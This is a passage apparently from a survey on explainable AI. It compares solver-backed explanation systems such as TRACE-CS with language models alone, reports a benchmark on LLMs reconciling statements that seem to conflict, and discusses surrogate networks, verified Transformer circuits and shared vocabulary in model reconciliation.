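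1. A language model, GPT-4.1, extracts the courses and semesters from the question and turns them into a logical query.
2. The student confirms that the system has understood the question.
3. A SAT-based program finds a minimal set of clauses that rules out the alternative, using the group's own explanation algorithm.
4. The system looks up an English label for each clause, which describes what the constraint means.
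5. GPT-4.1 combines the labels into a readable answer.

The solver therefore finds the reasons, and the language model only words them. Vasileiou and Yeoh compared the system with GPT-4.1 on its own, which received the schedule, the course descriptions, all the constraints and a few worked examples. They used 550 questions and judged the answers themselves:

| | TRACE-CS | GPT-4.1 alone |
|---|---|---|
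| Correct explanations | 100% | 54.1% |
| Correct when the question named one course | 100% | 62.0% |
| Correct when the question named six courses | 100% | 46.5% |
| Average length | 82 words | 159 words |
| Average time | 14.7 s | 4.3 s |

The perfect score is less surprising than it looks because, once the query is right, the solver can't return a set of clauses that fails to support the answer. Mistakes can enter only through the parsing, the wording or the constraints themselves. The test does show that GPT-4.1 rarely, if ever, spoiled a correct explanation by rewording it. The 54.1% figure is a poor guide to current language models, which reason much better than GPT-4.1, and Vasileiou and Yeoh expected newer models to narrow the gap. GPT-4.1 also tended to list most or all of the constraints instead of the few that mattered. Vasileiou and Yeoh don't say whether they counted such answers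 as wrong.

*Aurora* (2026), another course adviser, divides the work in a similar way. A database query proposes courses, a program in the logic language Prolog checks them against the rules, and a language model phrases the result. Measured against experts' recommendations, its precision and recall were 0.81 to 0.83, while a language model alone scored close to zero. But the model alone often suggested courses that don't exist, so access to the catalogue, rather than the logic, may explain much of the difference.

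TRACE-CS has no KB_h, even though its explanation algorithm comes from research on model reconciliation. It therefore gives the same reasons to a new student and to an adviser who knows every prerequisite. Adding a KB_h should be fairly easy, because the constraints are already clauses and the university has records of which courses a student has taken, though not of which rules they have read.

These hybrids explain the symbolic program but not the learned one. If the language model's output in TRACE-CS stresses one reason and plays down another, the clauses don't explain why.

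### Asking a language model to reconcile

A language model could also look for the reconciling statement itself. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) tested how well 13 models do this. Each model received two statements that seem to conflict and had to write one sentence that makes them compatible. In one example, the statements were that a single large clay pot cooked all of a group's food and that the group used multiple clay pots. One successful answer was that the pot wore out and the group replaced it several times.

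An explanation succeeded if it did not contradict the first statement and if the second statement followed from the first together with the explanation. This is close to a model reconciling explanation without retractions, with the first statement as the person's knowledge base and the second as the conclusion. "Followed" is looser here and means that a reader would take the statement to be most likely true.

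The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded on 62.6% of the 195 pairs when it reasoned before answering and on 62.1% when it didn't. The best open-weight model reached 54.4%, and the weakest result was 11.3%. Most models succeeded more often at avoiding a contradiction with the first statement than at making the second one follow.

Longer reasoning went with worse results. Each doubling of output length was associated with 44% lower odds of success, even after Chan and colleagues controlled for the model and for how many human annotators had called the pair contradictory. They noticed that some models found a good answer early and then kept redrafting it. But the annotators' votes are only a rough measure of difficulty, so the association may partly arise because hard pairs take longer.

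Another language model, Gemma-4-31B-it, judged the explanations. Two of the researchers checked 104 of them and agreed on 79. The judge agreed with them on 65 of those 79. Its precision of 0.571 implies that the researchers rejected 9 of the 21 explanations it accepted, so the success rates are probably somewhat too high. When GPT-5.6-sol was the judge instead, the success rates for most models hardly changed.

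The answers may also be false, because the test has no KB_a to establish, for example, whether the pot wore out. Chan and colleagues treat producing these answers as a first stage, after which something else checks them. An agent with records could do that checking. If a language model suggested telling Omar that the maintenance work started again this morning, the robot should pass this on only if its records entail it.

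### When the clauses only stand in for the network

If a network is too large to translate, one can train a simpler classifier, such as a decision tree, to imitate it, and explain that classifier instead. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that guarantees obtained this way may not hold for the original network.

High average agreement between a tree and a network doesn't guarantee that the tree's explanations are true of the network. Suppose the two give the same answer on 98 of every 100 inputs. An abductive explanation from the tree is a claim that certain values force the answer in every case that has them. If any input on which the two disagree has those values, the claim is false for the network. It can be false even for cases that look typical, since two classifiers can agree on an answer for different reasons.

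Model reconciliation can't detect this, just as it can't detect that the robot's records are out of date. Someone who uses the explanation to predict what the network will do next may be wrong, even though every step of the argument is valid.

Some stand-ins for a network produce explanations that are guaranteed to hold for the original. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses a smaller, abstract network, built so that any set of features sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. The approximate bounds in FAME have the same property. The explanations may be longer than necessary, because one that is minimal for the abstract network may contain features the original doesn't need. Including unneeded features is usually better than omitting needed ones, just as it is usually better for an agent to underestimate what its listener knows than to overestimate it.

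*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) applies solvers to Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It tries to verify only "circuits", small parts of the network that carry out a particular task. If a circuit is simple enough, the solver can check it directly. If it is too hard to encode, the solver checks a symbolic description of it instead, and the result then depends on how well the description matches the circuit. A more drastic option is to replace the original mechanism with a symbolic program, so that the clauses describe what the network now does. All the results hold only for a stated range of inputs.

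A verified circuit could supply part of a KB_a, because it would give the agent clauses that accurately describe one step of its reasoning. Most of the network would still have no such clauses, so the agent could explain only conclusions that depend on the verified parts.

### Words that both sides understand

Even a perfect translation of a network may be useless as an explanation. Its clauses would be about pixel values and the outputs of individual units, about which Ruth has no beliefs, so KB_h and KB_a would have almost nothing in common. The smallest update would be close to the full monolithic explanation. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* warns that being symbolic is hardly enough to make modern reasoning systems explainable.

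Someone therefore has to choose the terms in advance. *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) describes a standard way to do this by restricting explanations to a class of sentences specific to the subject. In TRACE-CS, the terms are courses, semesters and credits, and every clause has an English label. This works because a university's rules already consist of such terms. For the robot's classifier, "the camera sees a barrier" is probably the output of another neural network, though it looks just as simple. An explanation of why the robot avoids the corridor can then correctly describe how the robot combined its readings and still start from a false one. Ruth also can't learn from it why the camera's network classified a stack of chairs as a barrier.

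Both sides may also use the same word for different things. Suppose the robot's proposition p is true whenever its route planner gives corridor A a high cost, and a designer has labelled it "corridor A is impassable". The robot tells Ruth that the maintenance work makes the corridor impassable. Her knowledge base now entails that the robot takes corridor B, so the explanation passes the formal test. But she also concludes that nobody can walk through corridor A, which the robot has no evidence for. The solver can't detect the misunderstanding because it matches symbols, not their meanings. The designer could detect it by asking people what they would do after hearing the explanation. If they said they would send visitors the long way round, that would show the label is wrong.
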